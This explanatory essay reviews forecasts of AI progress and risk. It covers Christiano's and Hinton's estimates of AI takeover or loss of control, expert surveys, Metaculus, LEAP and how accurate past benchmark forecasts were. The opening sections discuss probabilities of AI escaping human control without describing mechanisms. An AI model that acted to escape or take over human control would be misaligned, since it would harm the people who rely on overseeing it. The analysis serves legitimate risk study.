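Soon after the lectures, Christiano gave more numbers to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, quotes the interview at length. The table lists these numbers with Christiano's other estimates from autumn 2026.

| When | Event | Period | Christiano's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| September | Catastrophic loss of control | 1 year | 4% |
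| September | Catastrophic loss of control | 3 years | 15% |
| October | AI that humanity could hardly defeat if it fought us | 6 to 18 months | "a real chance" |
| November, lectures | AI takeover | 6 to 12 months | "meaningful risk" |
| November, lectures | AI takeover | 3 years | "high risk" |
| November, lectures | AI takeover, if companies build AI as fast and as easily as they can | None given | About 50% |
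| November, Patel interview | Superintelligence, if development doesn't slow | 1 year | About one in three |
| November, Patel interview | Loss of control | 1 year | Nearer 10% than 1% |

His estimate of the risk over one year rose from 4% to something like 10% in about two months. He told Patel he had changed his mind because AI had done unexpectedly well at research problems in mathematics and computer science, and because a study of Anthropic by the research organisation METR suggested that the pace of AI progress had roughly doubled. He added that his most obvious past mistake was expecting slower progress.

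The one-in-three figure is the chance of superintelligence within a year, not the chance of disaster. Combined with the coin flip, a one in two chance of losing control of a superintelligence, it implies a risk of about 17% for the year. This is consistent with Christiano telling Patel that the risk would be "significantly more" than 10% without precautions that slowed development. The numbers could still be inaccurate, because they all express one person's judgement, and in the first lecture he said that someone else might say 10% or 90%.

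### The 18-month figure

On 11 November, Hinton said that he had been the one scaring people, by telling them that AI might become smarter than us within 10 years. "But I go to Paul's lectures," he said, and Paul Christiano "sort of says, this stuff might happen in the next 18 months". Hinton called that "terrifying" and said he was going to tell a group of government leaders about it that Friday.

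Freedom Bunker prints these words with a social media post claiming that Christiano had convinced Hinton that timelines might be as short as 18 months. In the quoted words, Hinton only attributes the figure to Christiano and gives his reaction to it. Eighteen months from the lectures is May 2028, while the range Hinton reportedly gave on Firing Line, in an interview released the same week, starts in late 2029.

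Hinton also simplified what Christiano had said. Hinton's "this stuff" seems to mean AI becoming smarter than people. In October, according to BetaKit, Christiano had used the range of six to 18 months for AI that would be very hard to defeat *if* it fought us, and in the second lecture he used it for a "material risk" of takeover. He didn't give 18 months as his best guess in either case.

### The Dublin summit

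The leaders of the 27 EU countries met in Dublin on 13 November for their first summit discussion devoted to AI. Hinton shared the opening session with Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French AI company Mistral.

Micheál Martin, the Irish prime minister, said afterwards that Hinton had argued strongly for global regulation of AI. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, said he had set out the "enormous risks" of "runaway AI" and urged Europe to start building a system of global governance. Neither mentioned 18 months or any other date in the remarks quoted in LBC's *AI should be for benefit rather than ‘ruination’ of mankind*, so their accounts don't show whether Hinton delivered the message as planned. Antena 3's *Politico*, a Romanian account of the news site Politico's reporting, gives only his usual estimate of a 10 to 20% risk of extinction in the coming decades.

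The leaders' response was muted. On his way in, the Latvian prime minister, Andris Kulbergs, said there were much more important things to discuss. According to Antena 3, the conversation moved between AI's threat to humanity and its economic benefits, and soon turned to Ukraine. The Brussels Times reported in *EU pushes €500b tech sovereignty plan as AI faces 2027 reckoning* that the leaders agreed to return to AI on 5 February 2027.

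### Jensen Huang's criticism

In September 2026 Jensen Huang, then chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, told the podcaster Ezra Klein that all of Hinton's predictions had been wrong. *Don't ship the product* (Dina, 2026) reports that his example was the advice to stop training radiologists. According to *Enough predictions* (Scribner, 2026), Huang called Hinton's 10% figure "not grounded on science" and said such predictions do harm, for instance by scaring young people away from college.

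Hinton's record is mixed. His 2015 forecast that computers would have common sense within a decade came fairly close. His 2018 forecast that neural networks would take a long time to match people at reasoning was wrong because progress was faster than he expected, whereas an alarmist would be more likely to err in the other direction. None of his date ranges for smarter-than-human AI has run out yet. The radiology forecast supports a narrower criticism, that Hinton underestimates how long a profession takes to change. Huang has a good case when he uses that forecast against predictions of mass unemployment, but it has little bearing on whether AI could escape human control.

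Huang's complaint about science is correct, and Hinton had conceded it a month earlier, when he told CNN that estimates like his amount to a "wild guess" because there isn't enough evidence to calculate a probability. But the same lack of evidence undermines Huang's claim to CBS News that there was a "0% chance" of 2030 being the end of the world (*Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"*). Hinton replied that nobody can accurately calculate the risks of a technology that has never existed before, according to Geo News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang slams 'AI godfather' over warning* (2026).

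Their figures hardly conflict, since they cover different periods. Someone could put the chance of extinction at close to zero by 2030 and at 10% by the 2050s.

Hinton also suggested that Nvidia has a commercial interest in rapid AI development. Huang told CBS News in response that his company's success depends on customers using AI safely. The technology site Gizmodo, cited by Infobae, pointed out that some AI safety organisations raise money too and benefit from a sense of urgency, though it thought it would be cynical to consider only that. Motives are a reason to check someone's evidence, but neither man has much evidence on this question.

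Hinton's best-known reply is that nobody would board a bus with a 10% chance of crashing. He made it in an October interview with the Guardian, which Common Dreams quotes in *Godfather of AI Denounces Trump as a ‘Corrupt, Senile Felon’*.

Most people would refuse to board a bus with even a 1% chance of crashing, so Hinton's conclusion may hold even if his 10% figure is ten times too high. The bus comparison is not evidence for the 10% figure itself.

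The comparison is weaker on what people lose by refusing. A passenger who stays off the bus loses a few minutes, while a society that delays AI also delays any benefits it would bring, which Huang expects to be large. Hinton answers that people can make up for a delay, but if AI takes over, he told the Guardian, "you don't get a second chance".

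## How surveys and forecasting platforms have revised their dates

Thousands of AI researchers brought their dates forward at about the time of Hinton's large revision in 2023, and so did forecasters on public websites. Some of those dates have since moved later.

### How the AI Impacts surveys produce a date

Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. For the 2023 survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues looked up everyone who had published in the previous year at five leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. They emailed about 20,000 people, offered them $50 each and received 2,778 replies, a response rate of 15%.

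They define HLMI as machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, excluding work such as jury service, where being human is an advantage in itself. Respondents forecast when HLMI would be feasible, even if nobody adopted it, assuming that nothing badly disrupted scientific work in the meantime.

Each respondent gave three points, for example 10% by 2030, 50% by 2045 and 90% by 2080. The team fitted each person's points with a gamma distribution, a standard smooth curve that starts at zero today and climbs towards 100%. They then averaged the probabilities from all the curves for each calendar year. The published median is the year in which this average reaches 50%.

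A median calculated this way may match nobody's opinion. If one researcher gives HLMI a 90% chance of arriving by 2040 and another gives it 10%, the average is 50%, so their joint median is 2040 even though neither of them puts the chance near 50%.

Adamczewski (2024) reanalysed the 2023 data in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* to see how much such choices matter. A gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it often misses one of a respondent's three points, but more flexible curves barely changed the overall result. Using the median probability for each year instead of the mean made a bigger difference. The combined forecast then reached low probabilities later and high probabilities sooner, because a few confident respondents no longer raised the figures for early years and a few doubters no longer lowered those for later years.

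### From 2061 to 2047

Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues published the peer-reviewed version of the paper in October 2025, under the same title. It gives the median forecasts from three survey rounds for HLMI and for the full automation of labour, the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people.

| Survey | Respondents | Median for HLMI | Median for all occupations |
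|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

The HLMI date moved by one year between the first and second rounds and by 13 years between the second and third, which were about 14 months apart. OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 between those two rounds. The date for a 10% chance of HLMI moved much less, from 2029 to 2027, so people planning for early arrival already had nearly as much reason to worry in 2022.

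Forecasts for individual tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a hit song, also changed less. Among the 32 tasks in both the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the expected dates for 21 moved earlier and 11 moved later, with an average shift of one year. Compared with 2016, the dates for 15 of 18 tasks had moved later. Some of that is unavoidable, because if people expect a task within six years and it takes longer, any new forecast has to be later. Still, researchers moved up the date for machines that can do everything while pushing back the dates for most of the tasks from the 2016 survey.

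Older surveys show even less of a steady shift towards earlier dates. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, polled experts in 2012 and 2013 and got a median between 2040 and 2050, earlier than the 2016 round. They used the older, easier definition of HLMI, which covers only most professions, and that could explain the difference. A 2019 survey described in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) had a median of 2060, but a comparison with answers from the 2016 survey showed the date moving later, from 2062 to 2076.

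Grace ran the fourth round in 2024, but a year later she still described the results as "coming soon" in AI Impacts' *FAQ* about its methods. In early 2026 Sarma and colleagues still used the 2023 round as the latest large expert survey. The often-quoted date of 2047 therefore reflects what researchers thought in October 2023.

### How wording changes the answer

Grace's team asked half of the respondents how many years it would take for the chance of HLMI to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. It asked the other half for the chance of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years. The team had assigned the groups at random, and both were describing the same event, so their curves should have matched.

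The curve from the first group reached 50% after 17 years, in 2040. The curve from the second took 34 years, until 2057. The published date of 2047 is a blend of the two. Adamczewski shows the same gap in the answers before anyone fitted curves to them:

| Chance of HLMI | Typical answer when asked for a year | Typical answer when asked for a probability |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | within 5 years | within 10 years |
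| 50% | within 20 years | within 40 years |

Asking for the probability at 10, 20 and 40 years doubled the forecast wait at both levels. One possible reason is that listing those years makes long waits seem normal. Grace and colleagues don't know which version of the question gives more accurate forecasts, so they weight both equally.

The choice between tasks and occupations matters even more. The 2023 medians for the two are 69 years apart, and the gap exceeded 60 years in every round. The researchers can't fully explain it. Only the HLMI question told people to assume that science would continue undisturbed. Before dating the automation of all occupations, respondents also had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, then name a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about particular jobs may have reminded them of obstacles to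 automation. Some may also have imagined companies actually replacing their staff, although the instructions told them not to.

People who quote the survey usually choose the earlier date. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cited it and found seven that mentioned either result. Six gave only the HLMI date, and one also gave the date for occupations. He prefers to pool the two questions. Together with his other changes, this gives a 20% chance of full automation by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. Individual researchers disagree widely, with a quarter putting the chance by 2048 below 1% and another quarter putting it above 60%.

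Both wording effects are larger than the 13-year revision, but they don't explain it, because Grace's team used the same wording in both years. The dates for tasks and for occupations both moved earlier between 2022 and 2023. Asking for probabilities produced later dates, but even the respondents asked that way in 2023 implied a shorter wait than the combined sample had in 2022.

The most extreme wording effect comes from a 2023 survey about risk by the Forecasting Research Institute. When its researchers asked for the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median answer was 5%. When they asked for odds of "1 in X" and gave examples of other unlikely events, the median was about 1 in 15 million, or 750,000 times lower, according to *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025). AI Impacts responds that researchers have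 seen an effect this large only once, and that nobody knows whether the lower answers are more reliable.

### The LEAP panel

In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, which surveys the same people repeatedly with new questions. The panel includes AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, people from industry, and superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions, mostly about geopolitics. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that members spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, compared with about 15 minutes for the AI Impacts survey.

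The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's first AGI forecasts, made in April and May 2026. AGI means a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms 90% of human professionals on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. It must also cost no more than five times as much as a person doing the same work. Panel members forecast when more than half of them would agree that AGI existed, rather than forecasting AGI directly.

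The median expert gave this an 80% chance of happening before 2100. Assuming it happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. The superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

The 2050 median assumes that AGI arrives at all, so it doesn't mean that "experts expect AGI by 2050". An 80% chance that AGI arrives this century, multiplied by a 50% chance that it comes by 2050 if it comes at all, gives a 40% chance by 2050. The combined forecast reaches 50% in about 2057. This calculation is rough because the two medians may come from different people.

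LEAP's date is later than the one AI researchers gave for HLMI two and a half years earlier, even though LEAP's event should be easier to achieve, since it excludes physical work and allows a higher cost. Waiting for a product to go on sale and for a majority of the panel to recognise it as AGI would add some delay. The panel also includes economists and policy researchers, who may expect slower progress than people who build AI.

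LEAP can't yet show whether its AGI date is moving, but its members have answered an older question a second time, about how much AI will matter by 2040. They used a ten-level scale on which electricity is at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 in nine months and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Across all participants, 74% stayed within one level of their first answer, while 15% went up by more than one level and 11% went down by more than one.

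The institute had to correct how it reported another LEAP question. It had asked members what share of the panel would say, in 2030, that events most resembled a scenario of rapid AI progress. It then presented the average answer, 23%, as the chance of that scenario. These are different quantities. If everyone were certain that 23% of the panel would choose the scenario and 77% would choose another, the scenario would have no chance of being the most popular choice. The institute changed the wording after critics pointed this out in November 2025, according to a comment on *Introducing LEAP* (2025).

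### Metaculus since 2020

Since 2020, users of Metaculus, a website where anyone can make forecasts and update them at any time, have been forecasting when AGI will arrive. The easier of the two main questions, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020), opened in January 2020. Its original rules, which Our World in Data (2023) reproduces, describe a single system that can pass a Turing test, interpret ambiguous sentences, do well on the mathematics section of an American college entrance exam and learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*.

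The harder question followed in August 2020. It requires one system to do all of the following:

- pass a two-hour Turing test in which judges try to expose it, using text, images and audio;
- assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari, or something equally difficult;
- average at least 90% on MMLU, an exam covering many academic subjects, with at least 75% in each;
- solve at least 90% of the problems in a programming test called APPS at the first attempt.

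The question's date depends on whichever requirement takes longest to meet, which may well be the model car. A system that could break into banks or automate AI research wouldn't count if it couldn't handle small plastic parts.

The community's median for this question fell by about 25 years in one year, The Decoder reported at the time. The later dates in the table come from the Metaculus site and copies kept by the Longterm Wiki, an online reference on AI risk.

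| When people made the forecast | Median date for general AI |
|---|---|
| About 2022 | Mid-2057 |
| About 2023 | October 2031 |
| February 2025 | Mid-2030 |
| Late October 2025 | June 2033 |
| Late February 2026 | April 2033 |
| Mid-March 2026 | September 2032 |

The median forecast for AGI moved three years later during 2025. Part of that shift would have happened even if nobody had changed their mind about AI. In February, the forecast gave a 25% chance of AGI arriving by the end of 2026. If that chance was spread evenly, about 9 percentage points of it fell in the months that had passed without AGI by October. Ruling out those months would alone push the median back by up to a year and a half. The rest of the shift must come from forecasters expecting slower progress, or from a change in who was forecasting.

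In early 2026, the Metaculus date for general AI moved earlier, while the date for *weakly* general AI moved later, from October 2027 to April 2028. An older copy of the Metaculus page showed December 2026 for weakly general AI.

Metaculus users can contradict one another too. In October 2025 they expected superintelligence about 33 months after weakly general AI. Adding that to their date for weakly general AI puts superintelligence in July 2030, three years before their date for general AI. Medians from separate questions don't add up exactly, and only 332 people had answered the question about superintelligence, compared with 1,800 for general AI. Even so, readers could get very different ideas of how much time is left depending on which date they took from the same page.

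Well-known forecasters have also moved their dates in both directions. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) tracks people who have published at least two forecasts with similar definitions. From 2023 to early 2025, most of them moved their dates earlier. Later in 2025, several moved them later, including Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, the forecaster Peter Wildeford, and Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, while only Benjamin Todd chose an earlier date. Everyone who revised their forecast between January and April 2026 moved it earlier.

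### What a revision shows

Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of AGI by 2035 at 50%, but expects to say 70% a year from now. Whatever makes them expect the higher number is a reason to believe it today, so they should already be saying 70%. In general:

forecast today = the average of next year's possible forecasts, weighted by how likely each one is

A good forecaster can still expect to change their mind. They might see a 60% chance that next year's AI models will impress them enough to raise the forecast from 50% to 70%. But then there is a 40% chance that the models will disappoint them, and the forecast must fall far enough to balance the possible rise:

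0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 20% = 50%

A disappointment should therefore cut the forecast to 20%. If the forecaster would instead stay at 50%, the average of next year's possible forecasts is 0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 50% = 62%, so they should say 62% now. FutureSearch applies this rule to its own forecasts and admits that it feels it knows which way its next revision will go, which is a sign that its present forecast is wrong.

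By this reasoning, a long run of revisions in one direction suggests that forecasters are reacting too slowly. Five independent revisions, each equally likely to go either way, have a 1 in 16 chance of all going the same way. The person in Hinton's story who keeps extending an exponential in a straight line would have to move their dates earlier every year.

The records above are much weaker evidence than that. The AI Impacts date for HLMI has been revised only twice, and two random revisions would go in the same direction half the time. The date for all occupations moved 28 years later, then 48 years earlier. Metaculus users and the people FutureSearch follows have changed direction twice since 2023. If anything, the pattern looks like one big surprise followed by smaller corrections.

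A single surprise can also change many forecasts at once. Hinton, Grace's respondents and Metaculus users all saw ChatGPT, so their revisions in 2023 are closer to one piece of evidence than to thousands. Surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power all show a move towards earlier dates, and Sarma and colleagues argue that this agreement makes the signal stronger. Their argument depends on the methods being independent, but the people using them follow the same news and read each other's forecasts.

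The rule also applies to the probability of an event by a *fixed* year, but a median date behaves differently because it moves a little later with every uneventful year. A forecaster might have a 90% chance of moving their median one year later and a 10% chance of moving it nine years earlier. These changes cancel out on average, so the forecaster is unbiased even though they will move the date later in nine years out of ten. We should therefore expect a good forecaster to move their median slightly later in most years, as happened in 2025. Moving it 13 years earlier requires substantial new evidence.

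Extrapolating from these revisions doesn't give a better date either. If researchers had kept moving their median date for HLMI 13 years earlier every 14 months, it would have been 2034 by the end of 2024 and 2021, a year already past, by early 2026.

Short-term forecasts provide better evidence of slow reactions. In late 2025, AI's scores on hard coding tests were already higher than most LEAP members had expected, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. Their dates for AGI aren't necessarily too late by the same proportion, since AGI also depends on skills that coding tests don't measure.

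### How far to trust the respondents

The most common objection to the AI Impacts surveys is that 85% of the people invited didn't reply, and those who did may be unusually excited or worried about AI. AI Impacts says that its invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress" and that 95% of those who answered at least one question finished the survey. Only about one in ten said that the social effects of smarter-than-human machines particularly interested them. A 15% response rate is also normal for a survey this large, and a similar survey of AI researchers in 2025 had a response rate of 4%.

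The organisers found that some groups were less likely to reply. Authors with more than 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to take part as the average person invited, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were 84% as likely to reply, and they expected HLMI 11 years sooner than everyone else. Correcting for their lower response rate would make the median forecast slightly earlier. Nobody can rule out a hidden difference in opinion between people who replied and people who didn't, but one participant in an online debate about the results, *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, thought it unlikely to be large. The biggest measured gaps between groups were about 1.5 to 1, so if 40% of respondents were worried about AI, the true figure might be 30% or 50%.

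The complaint that AI researchers have no training in forecasting is harder to answer. Grace and colleagues accept it, adding that experts in many subjects have done badly at predicting events in their own fields. LEAP offers a partial check because it includes superforecasters, who are skilled at prediction, and their date for AGI was only three years earlier than the experts'. This suggests that dates around the middle of the century don't result from a lack of forecasting practice. But the superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolved within months or a few years, so their record is little evidence of how well they can predict events as far off as 2047.

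The most serious problem is that some answers contradict each other. Besides the effects of wording, 196 respondents in 2023 gave lower probabilities for later years, which is impossible because the chance that something has happened by a given year can't fall as the year gets later. The team removed those answers. Grace defends the surveys by arguing that governments have to bet on some view of the future anyway, and that many informed guesses are often better than the unstated guess of whoever is in charge. She also points out that averages of poor guesses can be fairly accurate.

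Averaging many answers works when people's mistakes point in different directions and cancel out. Neither averaging nor a larger sample helps when a question's wording pushes most people the same way. With 20,000 replies instead of 2,778, Grace's team would know more precisely how researchers answer when asked for a year and when asked for a probability, but would still have to guess which answer to believe.

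## How far ahead forecasters have actually seen

Hinton's estimates of where the fog begins range from one to five years away. Other people's forecasts offer a way to check this if they gave a number and their deadlines have passed.

The usual measure of a yes-or-no forecast is the Brier score, which is the square of the gap between the probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecaster who gave an event an 8% chance scores (0.08 − 1)² = 0.85 if it happens and (0.08 − 0)² = 0.006 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. When the question asks for a quantity, such as a test score, forecasters can give a range. An 80% range should contain the true figure about eight times in ten.

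### Test scores up to a year ahead

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, offered prize money to professional forecasters on the platform Hypermind for predicting AI's best scores on four tests. His group had built one of them, MATH, from mathematics contest problems. The record on MATH was then 6.9%, and the forecasters expected it to reach 12.7% by 30 June 2022. Steinhardt reported in *AI forecasting one year in* (2022) that it had reached 50.3%. The forecasters hadn't expected a score above 50% until 2025.

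On MMLU, an exam that is also part of Metaculus's AGI question, the forecasters expected AI to score 57%, and it scored 68%. AI also did slightly better than forecast on a video test, but slightly worse at classifying images altered to fool it.

The MATH record came from a single model, Minerva, and its developers published the result on the day the forecasts fell due. If they had published it a day later, the forecasts would have looked much better. Hypermind's website also limited how wide a range people could enter. That limit can't fully explain the forecasters' miss, because Steinhardt had separately paid Samotsvety, a group with a good forecasting record, about $2,500 for a forecast with no such limit. Samotsvety gave roughly a three in four chance that the best MATH score in 2026 would be lower than the one AI reached in June 2022.

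Forecasts for the following year were more accurate. In July 2022 Steinhardt published his own forecasts for June 2023. According to his *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), the MATH record rose to 69.6%, a little below his median forecast, and the MMLU record was a little above his median for that benchmark. Metaculus users did about as well as he did. Hypermind's forecasters did well on MATH but again badly underestimated MMLU. At one point their median MMLU forecast was 72.5%, although Steinhardt calculated that combining the methods behind two existing models would already give 74.2%.

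By 2025 forecasters had more benchmark history. The website AI Digest asked 421 people to predict scores on five benchmarks at the end of that year. Half of them expected HLMI by 2030, so the group leaned towards expecting fast progress. The table shows their median forecasts and the results, from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. The starting scores include those of o3, which OpenAI announced while the survey was open.

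| Benchmark | Starting score | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine learning research problems (human experts = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing faults in real software | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: professional hacking contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

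Two of the medians were almost exactly right, and the worst was 20 points too low. Depending on the benchmark, between 70% and 87% of forecasters' 80% ranges contained the result, which is close to the 80% expected. The combined FrontierMath forecast was partly lucky, because the median was around 30% too low before o3 appeared and around 10% too high afterwards, and these errors partly cancelled out.

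The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* describes how AI Digest and its partners repeated the exercise for 2026, but final scores won't be available until the year ends. Some other forecasts for 2026 already look too slow. Several of these are about the time horizon measured by METR, which is the length of software task that AI can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

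In January 2026 the best measured model could finish five-hour tasks about half the time. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who came third in AI Digest's 2025 survey, predicted that this task length would reach 24 hours by December. She explained in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that the long-run trend pointed to a bit less than 20 hours, and she had added some in case progress was speeding up. By early March she thought her forecast was clearly too low. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, who also tend to expect fast progress, wrote in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that AI coding agents had improved faster than they expected over the previous three to five months.

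The LEAP panel had a similar experience with a stricter version of the measure, which requires an 80% success rate. When that survey opened on 20 April 2026, the record was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that on 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a new Anthropic model. In 18 days, the record had risen by more than four fifths of the increase that the median expert expected by the end of the year. METR had measured a model that already existed, so the panel had partly misjudged what AI could already do.

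### Effects outside the tests

Respondents to the 2025 AI Digest survey did worse at predicting AI's real-world effects. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined annual revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but the companies reached $30.4 billion. Only 58% of respondents' 80% confidence ranges for this question contained the right answer, the lowest share for any question that Epoch AI checked.

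AI Digest had given respondents an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the true one was nearer $6.4 billion. The forecast would still have been too low with the correct figure, because many respondents assumed that revenue would double or triple, and it grew 4.8-fold. Tripling $6.4 billion gives only $19.2 billion.

The same people overestimated how quickly public concern would grow. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem by the end of the year, and only about 0.6% did. Because they underestimated commercial adoption in the same survey, no single correction for caution or hype would have fixed both forecasts.

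The clearest case of forecasters expecting too much from AI comes from a laboratory experiment. In 2025 the nonprofit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt three tasks involved in reconstructing a virus: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. It randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models, including some with their biological safeguards removed. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues compared the results with forecasts that 77 people had made beforehand.

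| Share completing all three tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists' median forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast of all 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The difference between the two groups of novices was too small to distinguish from chance. Virologists, who knew the most about the work, gave the least accurate forecasts, though only 17 of them took part. They may have forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner.

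Company leaders have also made short-range predictions, and some are hard to score because they left out a detail. In March 2025 Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months and essentially all of it within 12. He didn't specify whose code he meant. Read plainly, as a forecast about the world's software, the prediction was much too fast. But that October Amodei said the 90% figure had come true within Anthropic and at some of the companies it worked with, so the prediction can fairly be called close about what the tools could do for the companies most eager to use them.

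Cotra's other forecasts for 2026 show how much the kind of task matters. In January she listed five tasks she thought AI had about an 80% chance of managing by the end of the year, and five harder ones she gave 20%. She reviewed them in August in *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026). From the easier list, AI had finished a Pokémon game, solved the hardest problem in that year's International Mathematical Olympiad and probably written a passable simple computer game. She couldn't tell whether an AI had organised a child's birthday party from start to finish, and she was sure none had organised a wedding for 100 guests.

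Overall, she thought AI was reaching her milestones 30 to 50% faster than she had predicted. She also warned that she had chosen tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which makes them easier for AI than most real work.

### Two years ahead

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 experts and superforecasters made predictions about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics and tried to change each other's minds. When the institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. Three of these were about AI test scores in 2024. The table gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the scores AI later achieved.

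| Test | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |

Both groups underestimated progress, and the superforecasters, who had the best general forecasting records, underestimated it more. Their first forecasts for MATH gave only a 5% chance of a score above 55% in 2024, and AI passed that score in 2023. They made those forecasts before taking Minerva's result into account, and later raised them.

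Technology sometimes falls short of two-year forecasts. The superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the climate experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. The superforecasters also expected machines to capture 320,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the experts expected 600,000, but the machines captured 10,000.

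Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both beat a sample of the educated public by a wide margin. But the typical individual in either group did no better than two mechanical rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than the typical individual's, but it still didn't clearly beat the trend rule. Many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, which mechanical rules predict well, though assuming no change would have given very inaccurate forecasts on MATH.

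### Three years and more

Forecasters in the same tournament predicted when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, an annual contest for school pupils. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has warned about AI for decades, had debated the same possibility in November 2021, and Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022) records their odds.

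| Forecaster | When | Chance of gold by 2025 | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters in the tournament | 2022 | 2.3% | 0.95 |
| Christiano | November 2021 | 8% | 0.85 |
| Experts in the tournament | 2022 | 8.6% | 0.84 |
| Yudkowsky | November 2021 | 16% (he said "at least") | 0.71 |

All of them would have scored far better by answering 50%. Yudkowsky did best, but he also thought gold was unlikely. He gave it twice the probability that Christiano did, so under the usual rule for updating on evidence, the result should double his credibility relative to Christiano's. Christiano endorsed that rule in general but advised against applying it strictly here, since each had spent only a few hours on the question.

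Christiano also gave a 4% chance that AI would solve the *hardest* problem in one of the four contests from 2022 to 2025. He was right to be cautious about such problems in 2025, when every system that reached the gold-medal standard failed the last problem, usually the hardest. A year later, several systems got perfect scores, according to Planned Obsolescence.

He had written in advance that a gold medal might raise his probability of AI transforming the world by 2040 from 25% to about 40%. Few forecasters commit to an update like this beforehand, though doing so stops them from deciding afterwards that a surprise didn't matter.

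Biology experts made a larger error about dates. For *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 biology and biosecurity experts and 22 leading general forecasters. Most participants thought AI wouldn't match a top team of virologists until after 2030 on the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures how well someone can troubleshoot laboratory procedures. OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey.

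That is an error of more than five years, but it isn't purely about AI progress. Participants also had to guess how well teams of virologists do on the test, because the researchers measured this only after seeing the forecasts, according to the abstract of *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that virologists working alone with internet access average only 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, while o3 scored 43.8%.

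The mistake also affects the participants' estimates of danger. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic killing over 100,000 people at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the virologists. Since AI had already done so, the second number applied. Yet when Parry and colleagues asked a different group about a similar disaster in 2028, the median was again 0.3%, and it fell to 0.2% after people saw the laboratory results. The two groups may have held different views, or people who say a test result would alarm them may be less alarmed when it arrives.

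The forecasts for the Olympiad and the virology test all underestimated the speed of progress. We see this pattern partly because underestimates come to light sooner than overestimates. A forecast of "after 2030" can fail at any time before then, but nobody can show that "AGI by 2030" is wrong until 2030. The long-range forecasts that have already failed will therefore mostly be ones that were too slow. Hinton's five-year prediction about radiologists was too fast, which we can know only because its deadline has passed.

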